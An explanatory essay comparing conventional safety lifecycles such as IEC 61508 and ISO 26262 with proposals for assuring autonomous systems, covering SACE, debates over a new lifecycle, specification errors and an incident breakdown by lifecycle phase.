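# Whether autonomous systems need a different safety lifecycle, and what iterative prototyping changes

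## What a safety lifecycle is, and what it assumes

A safety lifecycle is the sequence of steps engineers follow to find out how a system could hurt people, decide what protection it needs, build and check that protection, and keep it working until the system is retired. Engineers use safety lifecycles for railway signalling, emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants, radiotherapy machines and aircraft flight-control computers. These are conventional safety-critical systems, meaning that their failure can cause harm, their behaviour is specified in advance, and a person usually supervises them.

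The common reference across industries is IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. The second edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2010), replaced one from 1998, and several industries have derived their own versions. The version for road vehicles is ISO 26262, which *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (Mohan, 2018) describes as a car-specific form of the IEC's "meta-standard". The safety lifecycle runs from the concept until none of the safety systems is available for use, according to the IEC definition reproduced in *Safety Lifecycle* (USPAS, 2012), a set of slides from the US Particle Accelerator School.

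Most of this work concerns functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. A basic guide to the standard (IEC, 2004) gives the example of an electric motor that might overheat. A thermal sensor that cuts the current is functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety, because it does not respond to an input.

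### From concept to retirement

IEC (1997), a late draft of the first edition, divided the lifecycle into sixteen phases, each with its inputs and outputs. They are as follows, with a few merged.

| Step | Takes in | Hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Whatever people know of the equipment, its surroundings and the law | A description of the equipment and the likely sources of harm |
| Scope | That description | A boundary, and the outside events and accident causes to analyse |
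| Hazard identification and risk assessment | The boundary and the list of events | Hazards, the chains of events that lead to them, and the risk of each |
| Safety requirements | Hazards and risks | What each safety function must do, and how dependably |
| Allocation | The requirements | A system responsible for each function, with an integrity level |
| Planning | The requirements | Plans for installation, validation and maintenance |
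| Design and implementation | The requirements for one safety system | The built system, with confirmation that it meets them |
| Installation | The installation plan | A working system on site |
| Validation | The validation plan, requirements and allocation | Confirmation that the whole meets the overall safety requirements |
| Operation and maintenance | The maintenance plan | Continued safety, and a dated record of repairs |
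| Change | A request for modification | A modified system that is still safe, and a dated record |
| Retirement | A request to decommission | Safe removal, and a dated record |

The 2004 guide also includes an example small enough to follow from start to finish. A machine has a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade. During the concept and scope steps, the engineers learn how the machine works, who cleans it and what the law requires. They then draw a boundary around the motor, brake, cover and wiring, excluding the rest of the factory.

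A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. Here, the hazard is a blade that still turns while the cover is open, which causes harm only if someone's hand is there too. Engineers must look for hazards in every reasonably foreseeable circumstance, including faults and misuse, such as an operator taping the switch down to save time. They enter each one in the hazard log, a running record of known hazards, their causes, the measures against them and their status. For the blade, analysis might show that the brake must come on before the cover rises more than 5 mm, and that the blade must then stop within one second.

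Once it is clear what the protection has to do, risk assessment determines how dependable it must be. This requires estimating how bad the injury would be and how often someone is exposed to the hazard. If the guard fails, the operator could lose a hand or get a bruise, and someone might lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. The result is a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for how unlikely a dangerous failure of the safety function must be, with 4 the strictest.

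The grades correspond to numerical targets. For a function in frequent use, SIL 2 means an average of less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Under IEC, nobody can claim a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single system, which is one dangerous failure in about 114,000 years of running. (HSE's *Control systems*, a page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, calls a function that acts no more than once a year "low demand". The measure for these functions is the chance of failure each time they are needed, and the lowest chance that can be claimed is 10⁻⁵.) Nobody can test a system for 114,000 years, and there is generally no way to calculate a failure rate for design errors. So IEC allows engineers to treat the target as achieved if they have met all the standard's requirements for that function, which means the number in a safety assessment partly reflects how carefully people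 worked.

A safety requirement specifies both what the safety function must do and how reliably it must do it. In the guide's example, when the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the interlock must cut power to the motor and apply the brake so that the blade stops within 1 second, at SIL 2. An engineer can test the function with a ruler and a stopwatch. Once everyone agrees on the requirements, the team freezes them and the design that follows as a baseline, a version that nobody changes without controlling and assessing the change.

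Design and implementation commonly follow the V-model, named for the shape of its diagram. On the left arm, engineers break the requirements down level by level until each can be assigned to a component. On the right arm, they put the components together and check each level against the corresponding requirements on the left. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) takes a process of this shape as the baseline that a developer should already have. Requirements at each level must keep the intent of those above and trace back to them, and engineers look throughout for common causes that could defeat several protections at once. For the blade, the left arm ends with requirements that the switch open at 5 mm, the circuit drop out when the switch opens, and the brake have enough force. Testing on the right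 arm starts with the switch on a test bench and finishes with the whole machine.

The checks up the right arm are verification, which tests whether the system meets its specification, the written statement of what it must do and within what limits. Validation checks that the specification, and the system built to it, are right for the real use. A blade that stops in 0.9 seconds passes verification, but if operators can get a hand to it in half a second, validation ought to catch the problem. Engineers sometimes use "validation" more narrowly. The validation phase in IEC's draft confirms that the installed systems meet the overall safety requirements, so it could miss a mistake in those requirements. USPAS gives students a better question, whether the system solves the problems that the hazard analysis identified, though the answer depends on the quality of that analysis.

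The evidence from all these steps goes into the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. For the blade, it might be a few pages long.

Once the machine is in use, its brake linings wear, so someone has to regularly measure and record the stopping time. If the owner fits a heavier blade, it takes longer to stop and the one-second figure may no longer hold. The engineers must then go back to whichever earlier step the change affects, in this case the hazard analysis. Retirement also needs thought, because whoever dismantles the machine will remove the guard.

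Teams can return to earlier steps in the lifecycle. The IEC called iteration "an essential and vital part of development" and gave the example of a safety valve. A first analysis finds that the valve can fail open or closed. Once the controls have been designed in detail, someone notices that the valve can also oscillate. This is a new way for an accident to happen, so the team has to analyse the hazards again. Such iteration corrects the analysis when the design reveals something unexpected, but the valve's purpose stays the same throughout.

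### Four working assumptions

The safety lifecycle rests on assumptions that the designer of a blade guard has little reason to notice. One is that engineers can write down the intended behaviour before they build. IEC says the team must fully determine the safety requirements before designing the safety system. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) identifies a related assumption in ISO 26262, which attributes hazards to malfunction, meaning departure from the design intent, so a system that carries out its intent perfectly counts as safe. Practitioners knew long before driverless cars that specifications can be wrong. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) analysed 34 control-system incidents, and inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of them, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. The sample is small and the analysis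 dates from 1995, though HSE still considers the findings valid.

The lifecycle also assumes that the system's surroundings are bounded. A blade guard, for example, has to deal with one kind of event, a rising cover, in one place. Putzer and Wozniak (2020), in *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, argue that IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and the early version of ISO 21448, a companion standard for cars about functions that work as designed but still are not good enough, all implicitly assume a closed environment. That claim now looks too strong for ISO 21448. Koopman and Widen describe the 2022 edition as having engineers define an operational domain (the conditions in which the system is designed to work) and then search it for unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is reasonable. On their reading, the standard still assumes that engineers can produce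 a complete enough specification before release.

Many conventional systems also have a person who can step in. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability. Controllability is the driver's ability to avoid the harm by reacting in time, and is rated from C0 to C3. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) points out that this scale presupposes an attentive driver and so cannot apply directly to a car without one. Operators also keep the system inside its operational domain, though this role gets less notice. Aircraft designers, for example, can leave it to the pilot to avoid extreme weather. IEC 61508 is more careful here than ISO 26262, because analysts who count human intervention as protection have to record it, so later readers can see where the system relied on a person.

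Finally, the design seldom changes after approval. Koopman and Widen write that carmakers presume a vehicle is safe once it enters series production, and that a safety defect found later counts as a failure of development or manufacture, to be fixed by a recall or other remedy. The change procedure in IEC 61508 starts from a formal request and suits a machine whose owner modifies it occasionally. Even when changes were infrequent, those made after commissioning were the primary cause of 20% of the HSE incidents, the second-largest share.

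### Sense, understand, decide, act

An autonomous system is one that can make decisions without direct human control. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes the operation of such a system as a cycle of four steps. First, the system senses its surroundings, for example by measuring air pressure with a barometer. It then understands them by computing more abstract properties from the measurements, such as altitude from pressure, with corrections for temperature and weather. The measured and computed properties together form the world model, the system's internal picture of its situation. The system uses this model to decide on a course of action that serves its purpose, and then it acts, for example by moving, signalling or picking a raspberry. Its sensors detect how the action changed the surroundings, and the cycle repeats.

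Things can go wrong in this cycle without any component breaking. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi in San Francisco that was following a bus with a pivot in the middle. The car's sensors detected the rear half of the bus, but its tracking software discarded that half in favour of the front, and the car drove into the rear. The error was in the understanding step. A system can also make a bad decision from a perfect world model, and McDermid and colleagues give engineers a separate analysis for each kind of error. Developers often build the understanding step with machine learning, which trains software on examples, so nobody directly defines what the software should do.

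The lifecycle can still work when a system is autonomous. The Docklands Light Railway in London runs trains automatically, and McDermid and colleagues count it among the autonomous systems with good safety records. Its engineers can write down what a train must do, because a train on rails can do little except speed up, slow down, stop and open its doors. Physical barriers keep people off the track, and signalling controls the traffic. If something fails, the train, like the blade, can usually be made safe by stopping, since the signals hold the next train back, and nobody on board has to react within seconds. The track layout, on which much of the specification depends, does not change from week to week.

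A driverless car in a city fits none of the four assumptions well. People state its task loosely ("drive from York to London") and fill in unlisted details as they drive. Its surroundings are not closed off, and Koopman and Widen list incidents in which robotaxis dragged downed power lines along a street and drove through a construction zone into wet concrete. With no driver, the car itself must recognise that it is about to leave its operational domain, or has just left it, and respond acceptably. Stopping is no longer a dependable response. Emergency services in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Often the car had stopped because it could not handle the situation safely. Nobody has definitively shown that a person came to harm in these cases, but a delayed fire engine is a real risk, and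 a hazard analysis built around crashes can easily omit it. The design also changes after release, because use on the road exposes decisions that the maker then has to reverse. One driving automation system was recalled because its developers had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph.

Many systems fall between the railway and the robotaxi, and the setting can matter more than the machine. McDermid and colleagues observe that the same humanoid robot may work in a factory or look after people in a retirement home. Its hazards differ between the two settings.

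Researchers disagree about what must change in the lifecycle. McDermid and colleagues favour supplementing established methods, while Putzer and Wozniak propose a reference lifecycle with an added phase. Whichever side is right, engineers still need to know how to proceed if the specification may be wrong when building starts, and how far they can trust what they learn from models and prototypes (partial or early versions, built to learn from).

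## Which activities carry over, and whether a new lifecycle is needed

Suppose a company that makes factory machines wants to build a robot that carries parcels around offices by itself. It must decide how much of its existing safety process to keep. In York's SACE guidance, Hawkins and colleagues take the existing process as given and describe only what autonomy changes in it or adds to it. The SACE activities run alongside the existing ones.

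### The baseline argument in SACE

SACE covers development from the initial system concept to the safety requirements for subsystems, and then verification of the subsystems and the whole system. It does not cover individual components, though York has a companion guide for those built with machine learning, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems). SACE has no activities for operation after deployment, and it deals with one autonomous system at a time, not fleets that work together. It also leaves the developer to determine how safe is safe enough, which Hawkins and colleagues admit can be extremely hard, partly because people may not accept the same risk from an autonomous system as from an ordinary one.

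The main product is a safety case. One of York's examples, an office delivery robot, shows how the case's baseline argument works. The top claim is that the robot is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. The developer supports this by claiming that the robot is safe inside its operating context and stays safe outside it. The operating context consists of the operational domain (corridors, doors, staff walking about), the tasks the robot does unaided (driving, but not loading, which a person does) and the scenarios it will meet, such as someone coming round a blind corner towards it.

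For safety inside the context, the developer first argues that the robot's rules of safe behaviour, which Hawkins and colleagues call the safe operating concept, deal with every hazardous scenario. One rule might be that the robot slows down before a corner. The developer then has to argue, at every level of the design, that the robot as designed keeps to the rules. Slowing before corners is a requirement on the whole robot, and one level down it might become requirements that the map show every corner and that the brakes respond quickly enough. At each level the developer produces evidence that the design meets the requirement, hands it down in more detailed form, or does both. The developer must also show that the design choices have not introduced unacceptable failures of their own. For example, a robot that finds corners from a stored map may drive at full speed round a corner that was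 added after the map was made.

In their diagrams, Hawkins and colleagues leave white the elements that a safety case for any system would need, and colour those that are new with autonomy or most affected by it. Each coloured element has its own stage of work. The eight stages are operating context, hazardous scenarios, safe operating concept, safety requirements, design, hazardous failures, operation outside the operating context, and verification. Some of these stages are existing work that autonomy makes harder. A blade guard, for example, also has safety requirements, a design and tests, but it has hardly any equivalent of the stage for operation outside the operating context, because somebody switches the machine off.

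Much of the coloured work goes into justifying things that an ordinary safety case can often take as given. An ordinary case for the robot would list its hazards and show how the design controls each one. Under SACE, the developer must also argue that the list is good enough, and that the operating context and safe operating concept are too. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty that comes with autonomy. The structure of the argument stays much the same.

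### Activity by activity

SACE leaves the existing process unchanged, so a developer still has to work out which parts of it autonomy affects. The activities fall into the following groups.

| Activity | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety planning | Unchanged | Someone still decides who does what and when, though the plan needs room for more rounds of work |
| Hazard log | Unchanged | A record works the same way however many hazards there are |
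| Hardware failure analysis | Unchanged | Motors and brakes break in the same ways, though perhaps with nobody there to deal with the consequences |
| Assurance of conventional software | Unchanged | Much of the system is still ordinary code with a written specification |
| Retirement | Unchanged | Dismantling exposes people to the same physical hazards |
| Independent assessment | Different emphasis | Assessors need independent data as well as independence from the developers |
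| Configuration control | Different emphasis | It must cover training data and learned models, and releases come faster |
| Common-cause analysis | Different emphasis | Learned components can share weaknesses that are hard to find |
| Scope | Different emphasis | The surroundings need more detail: a glass door matters if the robot's laser sensor cannot detect it |
| Hazard and risk analysis | Different emphasis | Hazards depend on what the system decides and on the scene around it |
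| Safety requirements | Different emphasis | Engineers have to connect each requirement to the data that teach the system |
| Integrity levels | Different emphasis | The standards' lists of approved methods do not fit learned components |
| Verification and validation | Different emphasis | It is harder to say when testing has covered enough, or what counts as a pass |
| Safety case | Different emphasis | It must keep up with a system that goes on changing |
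| Operation and change | Different emphasis | Use turns up situations nobody foresaw, so monitoring and modification become routine |
| Analysis of the system's understanding and decisions | Added | A person used to do the understanding and deciding |
| Assurance of training data and learned models | Added | Conventional software has no equivalent |
| Comparison of live inputs with training data | Added | A learned component may be unreliable on inputs unlike those it learned from |
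| Safety outside the operational domain | Added | Nobody may be there to take over |

Hardware failure analysis is the least controversial activity to carry over. Engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis, listing the ways each part can fail and tracing what happens next. McDermid and colleagues keep the classical version. Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, reject much of established practice but accept that it can handle failures of electromechanical parts, which they consider a small share of the risk. Autonomy does change the effects of a failure, however. If a crewed ship loses propulsion, the people on board can drop anchor or arrange a tow. McDermid and colleagues point out that ordinary failures become harder to manage with nobody there, so an engineer who copies the effects from an old analysis of a crewed ship will get some of them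 wrong.

Conventional software also keeps its existing processes, which McDermid and colleagues use for every part that is not machine learning. For the learned parts, Putzer and Wozniak cite an analysis of 34 methods that ISO 26262 lists for developing units of software. It found that most could apply to machine learning and that seven would need adapting. One that carries over is initialising variables, or giving each one a starting value. This prevents errors in the program that runs a neural network, but it doesn't help the network recognise a cyclist. The count is therefore weak evidence of how much of the risk the old methods cover.

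Planning and the hazard log both grow. Under SACE, a developer may go through the stages several times, because a design decision can reveal a hazard that the first analysis missed. A plan that budgets for only one pass will fall short. For autonomous vehicles, Sifakis and Harel cite a list of 176 types of hazard in nine categories. A log can easily hold 176 entries, but it records only the hazards people have found, and its length doesn't indicate what they have missed.

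Independent assessment is less certain to carry over than it seems, because it depends on the data the assessors test with. In *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety*, Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2018) work through an invented system that reads medical scans and decides whether a patient gets treatment, the all-clear or another scan. They want a separate team to check the system on separate data, but say it is unclear how independent the data must be. For example, if both sets of scans come from one hospital, neither team may notice that the system fails on patients the hospital rarely sees. Guidance from the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a UK-based professional network, allows the assessors' data to overlap with the developers'.

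Configuration control means knowing which version of everything is in the product. For a learned component, that includes the training data. Putzer and Wozniak observe that a neural network has no explicit requirements specification, and that the data embody its requirements instead. If so, replacing a batch of images changes the specification, and the team should assess that change as carefully as a reworded requirement. Alexander and colleagues expect autonomous systems to get software updates much more often than aircraft do, so there will be many such changes to assess.

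To see why common-cause analysis matters, suppose each of two obstacle detectors misses one obstacle in a thousand. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same obstacle once in a million. But if one miss in ten has a cause that affects both, they fail together about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. With conventional hardware, engineers know to look for shared power supplies, floods and faulty batches. Two neural networks trained on the same images may both miss the same unusual pedestrian, and engineers can't find that shared weakness in a wiring diagram. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) report from a seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany that researchers still need to learn how to identify common causes in redundant learned components. The participants also warned against claiming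 that components are diverse without proof that they differ enough.

Among the existing activities, integrity levels are the hardest to carry over. For conventional software, engineers achieve a level by applying the methods that the standard lists for it. Adler and Klaes (2022) explain in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* why a similar list for machine learning would be hard to write. The new methods should be as effective as the existing ones at the same level, but the standards never state how effective those are. The standards set numerical targets only for random hardware faults and treat every software fault as systematic, meaning built into the design.

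Using the numbers anyway does not help. A SIL 4 function should fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of learned classifiers on common tasks between one in ten and one in a thousand, so they would fail between ten and 10,000 times too often, depending on which ends of the two ranges are compared. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because SIL 4 is the strictest grade, the error rates date from 2022, and one wrong classification need not be dangerous if the system classifies again a moment later.

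Adler and Klaes would replace the list with an assurance case, a structured argument related to the safety case. The developer would first show that conventional software could hardly do the job, and then limit the consequences of wrong answers, for example by having other software check whether the answers are plausible. The last step would be to argue that failures are as rare as is reasonably practicable and rare enough to meet a target. When Adler and Klaes discussed this with people from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies, some practical objections came up. Auditors lack objective criteria that would lead them to the same verdict, and people with a strong background in both safety and data science are extremely rare.

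Of the added activities, comparing live inputs with training data best shows how a learned component differs from a switch. If *x* is a scan and *y* is the correct diagnosis, three things can change. The inputs, P(*x*), can change when the hospital buys a new scanner. The mix of diagnoses, P(*y*), can change because more of the patients are ill. The relationship between them, P(*y*|*x*), can also change, so that the same image now calls for a different diagnosis. Alexander and colleagues describe all three, say that techniques exist to detect each, and count the problem among those that engineers are close to solving. But they have in mind a hospital where images come only from approved scanners, and no such filter controls what reaches the cameras of a delivery robot or a car.

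### The case for keeping the lifecycle

McDermid and colleagues hold that the established principles of safety engineering still apply to autonomous systems. For example, engineers must still find single points of failure and eliminate or mitigate them. But they think the methods need supplements or revision. In their view, the most basic difficulty is that a machine now makes decisions without a person's understanding of context, and machine learning is a secondary, though very important, challenge. On this view, a driverless car without machine learning would still need new methods.

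Their own supplement has five parts. SACE covers the whole system, and AMLAS covers the learned components. Separate analyses of understanding and decisions come between these two, and both produce safety requirements for the parts below them. The fifth part concerns ethics and whether society would accept the system. Each part contributes to the overall safety case, which also keeps its conventional content.

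Practical support for this position comes mainly from AMLAS, which developers had used more widely than SACE by 2024. McDermid and colleagues mention its use for a satellite that detects wildfires, a system that advises doctors on treating sepsis, and a pedestrian emergency braking system, which was assessed by a team that included no AMLAS developers. These cases suggest that engineers can build a safety argument for a learned component and attach it to a conventional one. They are weaker evidence about a whole system that makes its own decisions in an open environment. McDermid and colleagues also concede that their approach does not specify precisely how much evidence a safety case needs. They write that the long-established model of how faults lead to errors and errors to failures needs reconsidering, which is slightly at odds with the claim that the principles still hold.

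The Safety-Critical Systems Club's working group on autonomous systems reaches a similar position for more practical reasons. Alexander and colleagues, writing for the group, decided to consider the whole lifecycle without prescribing one, because developers already work in many different ways and guidance tied to a single process would be useless to many of them. They also decided not to restate ordinary practice. Autonomous systems have essentially all the safety concerns of conventional ones, so it is easy to fill a document with familiar advice, especially when the new problems are intimidating. They cite a 2007 US Department of Defense guide to unmanned systems as an example of this, though they add that its intended readers were probably not safety engineers.

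The working group sorts problems into those that engineers are close to solving, those with no clear route to a solution, and those that may have no solution. Alexander and colleagues doubt that anyone could safely deploy "anything of note" after solving only the easiest group. For example, the invented scan reader, unlike the blade guard, has no safe state to fall back on. Treatment has serious side effects, the all-clear may leave an illness untreated, and asking for another scan causes delay. Alexander and colleagues argue that if engineers cannot show that such a narrow system is safe, they have little chance of doing so for autonomous cars or robot surgeons.

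In keeping with the group's principles, the club's 2022 guidance is not tied to a particular lifecycle and assumes that developers also apply the general standards. SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) takes the same approach. The 2022 version sets objectives and lets developers choose how to meet them. Several projects had applied an earlier version, but the club did not yet consider the objectives "proven through use" and said they were based more on theory than on practice.

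York and the working group agree, but their views are not independent. Four of the seven people who wrote SACE also wrote the paper by McDermid and colleagues, and a fifth, Rob Alexander, is the first author of the working group's paper.

### The case for changing it

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, disagrees most sharply. He writes in *Autonomous Systems* (2018) that the move to autonomous systems "renders obsolete" the current techniques and standards for critical systems, including ISO 26262 and the aviation software standard DO-178B.

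His argument concerns the evidence such standards require. Engineers first show that a model of the system meets its critical goals when everything works and the surroundings are reasonably predictable. This is hard for an autonomous system because they must turn broad goals into checkable requirements, faithfully model a machine in the physical world, and include learned components whose inner workings nobody can interpret. Engineers then consider the harmful events that could upset the model. For each event, they design a way to detect it, contain it and recover from it, and they set aside enough resources for the worst case.

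For a blade guard, the second step takes an afternoon. For road vehicles, Sifakis points to a US Department of Transportation typology whose 37 categories cover 99.4% of light-vehicle crashes. The first category, "vehicle failure", needs a long analysis of its own, because the right response to a failure depends on the conditions at the time. His opponents could argue from the same figures that 37 categories is a manageable list for nearly all crashes. But the list describes crashes on ordinary roads, where almost every vehicle had a human driver, and its compilers would not have thought to include a car towing a power line down the street.

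Sifakis and Harel extend the criticism to the V-model, which relies on knowing the requirements at the start. They call this unrealistic even for complex systems without autonomy, because companies usually build those by modifying earlier ones. The objection therefore applies to much of industry and gives no special reason to treat autonomous systems differently.

Their case is stronger for groups of autonomous systems. If four driverless cars reach a four-way stop together and each follows the right-of-way rule exactly, they can wait for each other forever. The junction is blocked even though every car passes its own safety analysis. York's approach is weak here too, because SACE covers a car's interactions with others but not the extra problems of systems that work together.

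It is much less clear what would replace the old methods. Sifakis wants systems that manage their resources and recover from trouble adaptively while running, instead of separate defences that engineers set at design time, but he writes that the conditions for a rigorous way of designing them are far from being in place. Five years later, he and Harel called the search for a rigorous alternative to the V-model "entirely open". In the meantime, they recommend a hybrid in which engineers use established modelling for the decision-making parts and verify those parts on the assumption that the learned components are correct. They regard simulation and testing as the only realistic check on the whole system. A company that accepted their criticism would therefore still do a good deal of conventional safety engineering, and would have no finished lifecycle to switch to.

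Putzer and Wozniak propose a lifecycle that resembles the IEC's, with two additions. The first is a "solution level" above the system level, where the team describes the whole setting, including the users and everything else the system deals with, and decides which tasks go to the machine and which to people. They argue that most hazards come from placing a system in its surroundings rather than from the system alone. For the parcel robot, this is where the team decides that a person will do the loading.

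The second addition makes AI a third technology, alongside hardware and software, with its own development track. Developing a neural network is roughly similar to programming, in that choosing an algorithm is a little like choosing a language, but it ends in training rather than writing code. Different kinds of AI also have little in common, so each gets a "blueprint", a template process that takes in requirements and returns a component with a measure of confidence, λ<sub>AI</sub>. This measure is based on the failure rate λ that engineers use for hardware. Putzer and Wozniak say that λ<sub>AI</sub> must be calculated differently, but they leave the details to later papers. This is a serious gap because the component's qualification would depend on λ<sub>AI</sub>.

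### What the Dagstuhl seminar found missing

At the Dagstuhl seminar in April 2024, researchers and engineers, many of them from industry, directly compared the safety of AI-based systems with that of conventional ones. The opinions in their report can't be traced to individuals, so the report counts only as expert judgement.

According to the report, engineers in a conventional project build a tree of requirements and apply more rigour where a failure would do more harm. This works because they have fault models, which are tested theories of how things go wrong. Hardware follows physical laws and software follows logical ones, so engineers know what to control, what to test and where to look for faults. Learned models are hard to explain in either way. Without a theory of how they work or fail, engineers can collect many test results without knowing whether they have tested the right things.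 Similarly, in 2018 Alexander and colleagues knew of no generally accepted list of typical neural network errors, or of ways to detect and correct them.

The seminar concluded that, for now, the lack of understanding limits learned components to functions whose failure people are willing to accept. It also concluded that developers should use these low-criticality applications to gather experience that could help develop a theory.

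Participants in another session, on requirements, sounded less worried. In their view, safety is a property of the whole system, so using AI in some components should not radically change how engineers approach it. Engineers need to apply existing activities more rigorously and add a few new methods to fill specific gaps. One gap is between requirements and data. An engineer writes "pedestrian" in a requirement, but the network processes patterns of pixels, and nothing guarantees that the two match. The participants thought that for many complex systems, the only way to close this gap may be to test the system, refine the requirements and test again.

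The two conclusions are compatible. A developer can keep the whole lifecycle and still find that nobody knows how to produce the evidence it requires about a critical learned component. One workaround is to surround the learned component with conventional software that keeps it within safe limits. Seminar participants considered this promising, especially in aviation, but noted that the surrounding software takes away much of the component's ability to cope with new situations, which is the main reason for using a learned component.

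### Where the disagreement is about facts

Some of the dispute is over the meaning of "lifecycle", and all three positions could be right. Putzer and Wozniak use the word for the logical order of the activities, and say that a team can follow that order in a waterfall, a V or a spiral. Sifakis and Harel attack the V, which is one way of organising the work. The working group declines to impose a lifecycle, by which it means a process that companies would have to adopt.

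The new phase also overlaps with existing steps. The solution level covers the IEC's concept and scope steps more thoroughly and adds the division of tasks. Under SACE, the developer already does much of the same work by defining the operational domain, the autonomous tasks and the scenarios. Whether a company calls this work a phase, a stage or a better scope step should make little difference to how its engineers do it, but making it a named phase might make them more likely to do it, since a named phase tends to come with a budget and someone in charge.

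There are fewer factual disagreements. One is whether engineers can find enough of the hazardous scenarios before release. McDermid and colleagues think engineers can realistically identify hazards scenario by scenario, and ask for an argument that the scenarios are sufficient. Sifakis and Harel think that working case by case is inadequate when the surroundings are unpredictable. Operating records could help settle this if developers counted the hazards found in service that were missing from the hazard log, and published whether the number was falling. Developers could also measure how often redundant learned components fail together, which would show whether redundancy helps as much with these components as it does with brakes.

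So far the case for an entirely new lifecycle is weak, because its strongest advocates keep many of the old activities and have no complete replacement for the rest. It is also unproven that supplementing the existing lifecycle is enough where a learned component's mistakes can kill. Robotaxis depend on such components to recognise people and vehicles, whereas the Dagstuhl participants had low-criticality uses in mind.

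## How a system can meet its specification and still be unsafe

In any lifecycle, engineers build a system to a written specification and check the result against it. If the specification is wrong, they can do both perfectly and still deliver a dangerous system.

### Specification, environment and requirement

*Chapter 33. Control*, part of *What Went Wrong?*, a book about accidents in process plants, describes a site that used its water supply for firefighting. If the pressure fell, an alarm sounded and staff could bring in water from elsewhere. One day someone shut off the supply by mistake, but the pressure trapped in the line kept the alarm from sounding. The alarm met its specification, which was to detect low pressure, but its designers wanted to know whether water was available.

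Requirements engineers, whose job is to establish what a system has to do, have a short formula for this. Kang, in *The Role of Environmental Deviations in Engineering Robust Systems* (2021), uses it as a starting point:

S, E ⊢ R

S is the specification of the machine, E is a set of assumptions about its environment, and R is the requirement, the result people want in the world. The formula means that if the machine satisfies S and the assumptions in E hold, R must follow. For the water supply, R is that staff get a warning whenever there isn't enough water to fight a fire. S is that the alarm sounds when the pressure at the gauge drops below a set value. E is that the pressure drops whenever the supply fails. S and E imply R, but the closed valve made E false.

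The same alarm could also fail its purpose because a requirement is missing or wrong. If nobody required it to work during a power cut, it could meet its specification and still stay silent when the water failed in a fire that had already cut the electricity. If the designers specified that it should sound at 2 bar when the hoses need 4, it would stay silent at 3 bar even though the hoses would not have enough water.

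Machine learning lets developers build a system without a written requirement. Suppose the company replaces the pressure switch with a model trained on past readings, which staff have labelled "available" or "failed". The labels replace a written definition of failure. If the pressure dropped in every recorded failure, the model will learn to detect pressure drops. It may also get a perfect score on test readings from the same records, and the company may take that score as proof of R.

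These categories overlap, but the label matters little as long as somebody fixes the problem. Engineers can treat the closed valve as a false assumption and lock the valve open to make the assumption true, or they can treat it as a missing requirement and have the alarm sound when the valve closes. Kang describes the second approach as building a revised machine, S′, that still achieves R in the changed environment, E′.

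E also includes the people who use the machine. The designers of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's bloodstream, may assume that the operator enters the prescription correctly. Kang's best-known example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave fatal overdoses when operators changed the settings quickly. A false assumption was only part of the cause, because the software also had an ordinary programming fault in how it handled those changes.

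### Why verification misses these errors

Verification checks the machine against S. To verify the water alarm, an engineer lowers the pressure, hears the alarm and records a pass. Ten thousand more tests of this kind would also pass, because S does not mention a valve. Closing the valve would quickly reveal the problem, but that would be testing E, which is validation, and an engineer would think to try it only after doubting the assumption.

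Mathematical proof has the same limit. A proof that S and E imply R remains correct when E is false, but it no longer shows that R holds at the site. Automated tools can catch some errors in a specification, such as two requirements that contradict each other, but they cannot detect that a consistent specification describes the wrong thing.

*Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a textbook chapter, therefore predicts that expert review will find most safety-related specification errors, ahead of automated tools and formal proofs. This is a judgement from experience, partly with the specification of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and the chapter gives no counts to support it. The chapter recommends writing specifications that experts can read easily and, where possible, run as simulations, so that they can see what they have asked for. Building a prototype serves a similar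 purpose. The chapter also recommends recording assumptions and reasons in the specification itself, so that engineers can find and check them later. Many accidents happen because a later change breaks an assumption of the original hazard analysis.

ISO 21448, a car industry standard, calls this kind of error an "insufficiency of specification", meaning a specification, often an incomplete one, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when particular conditions trigger it. It is one of the standard's two kinds of "functional insufficiency". The other is a performance insufficiency, which is a technical limit, such as a camera that cannot pick out a cyclist in fog. Closing the valve was the triggering condition for the water alarm, which had an insufficiency of specification from the day it was designed, so a better pressure gauge would not have helped.

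### Incidents by lifecycle phase

The HSE review of 34 control-system incidents lets readers compare specification errors with errors from other phases. FMLink gives the percentage for each phase, and the sample is small enough to convert these back into numbers of incidents.

| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
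| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

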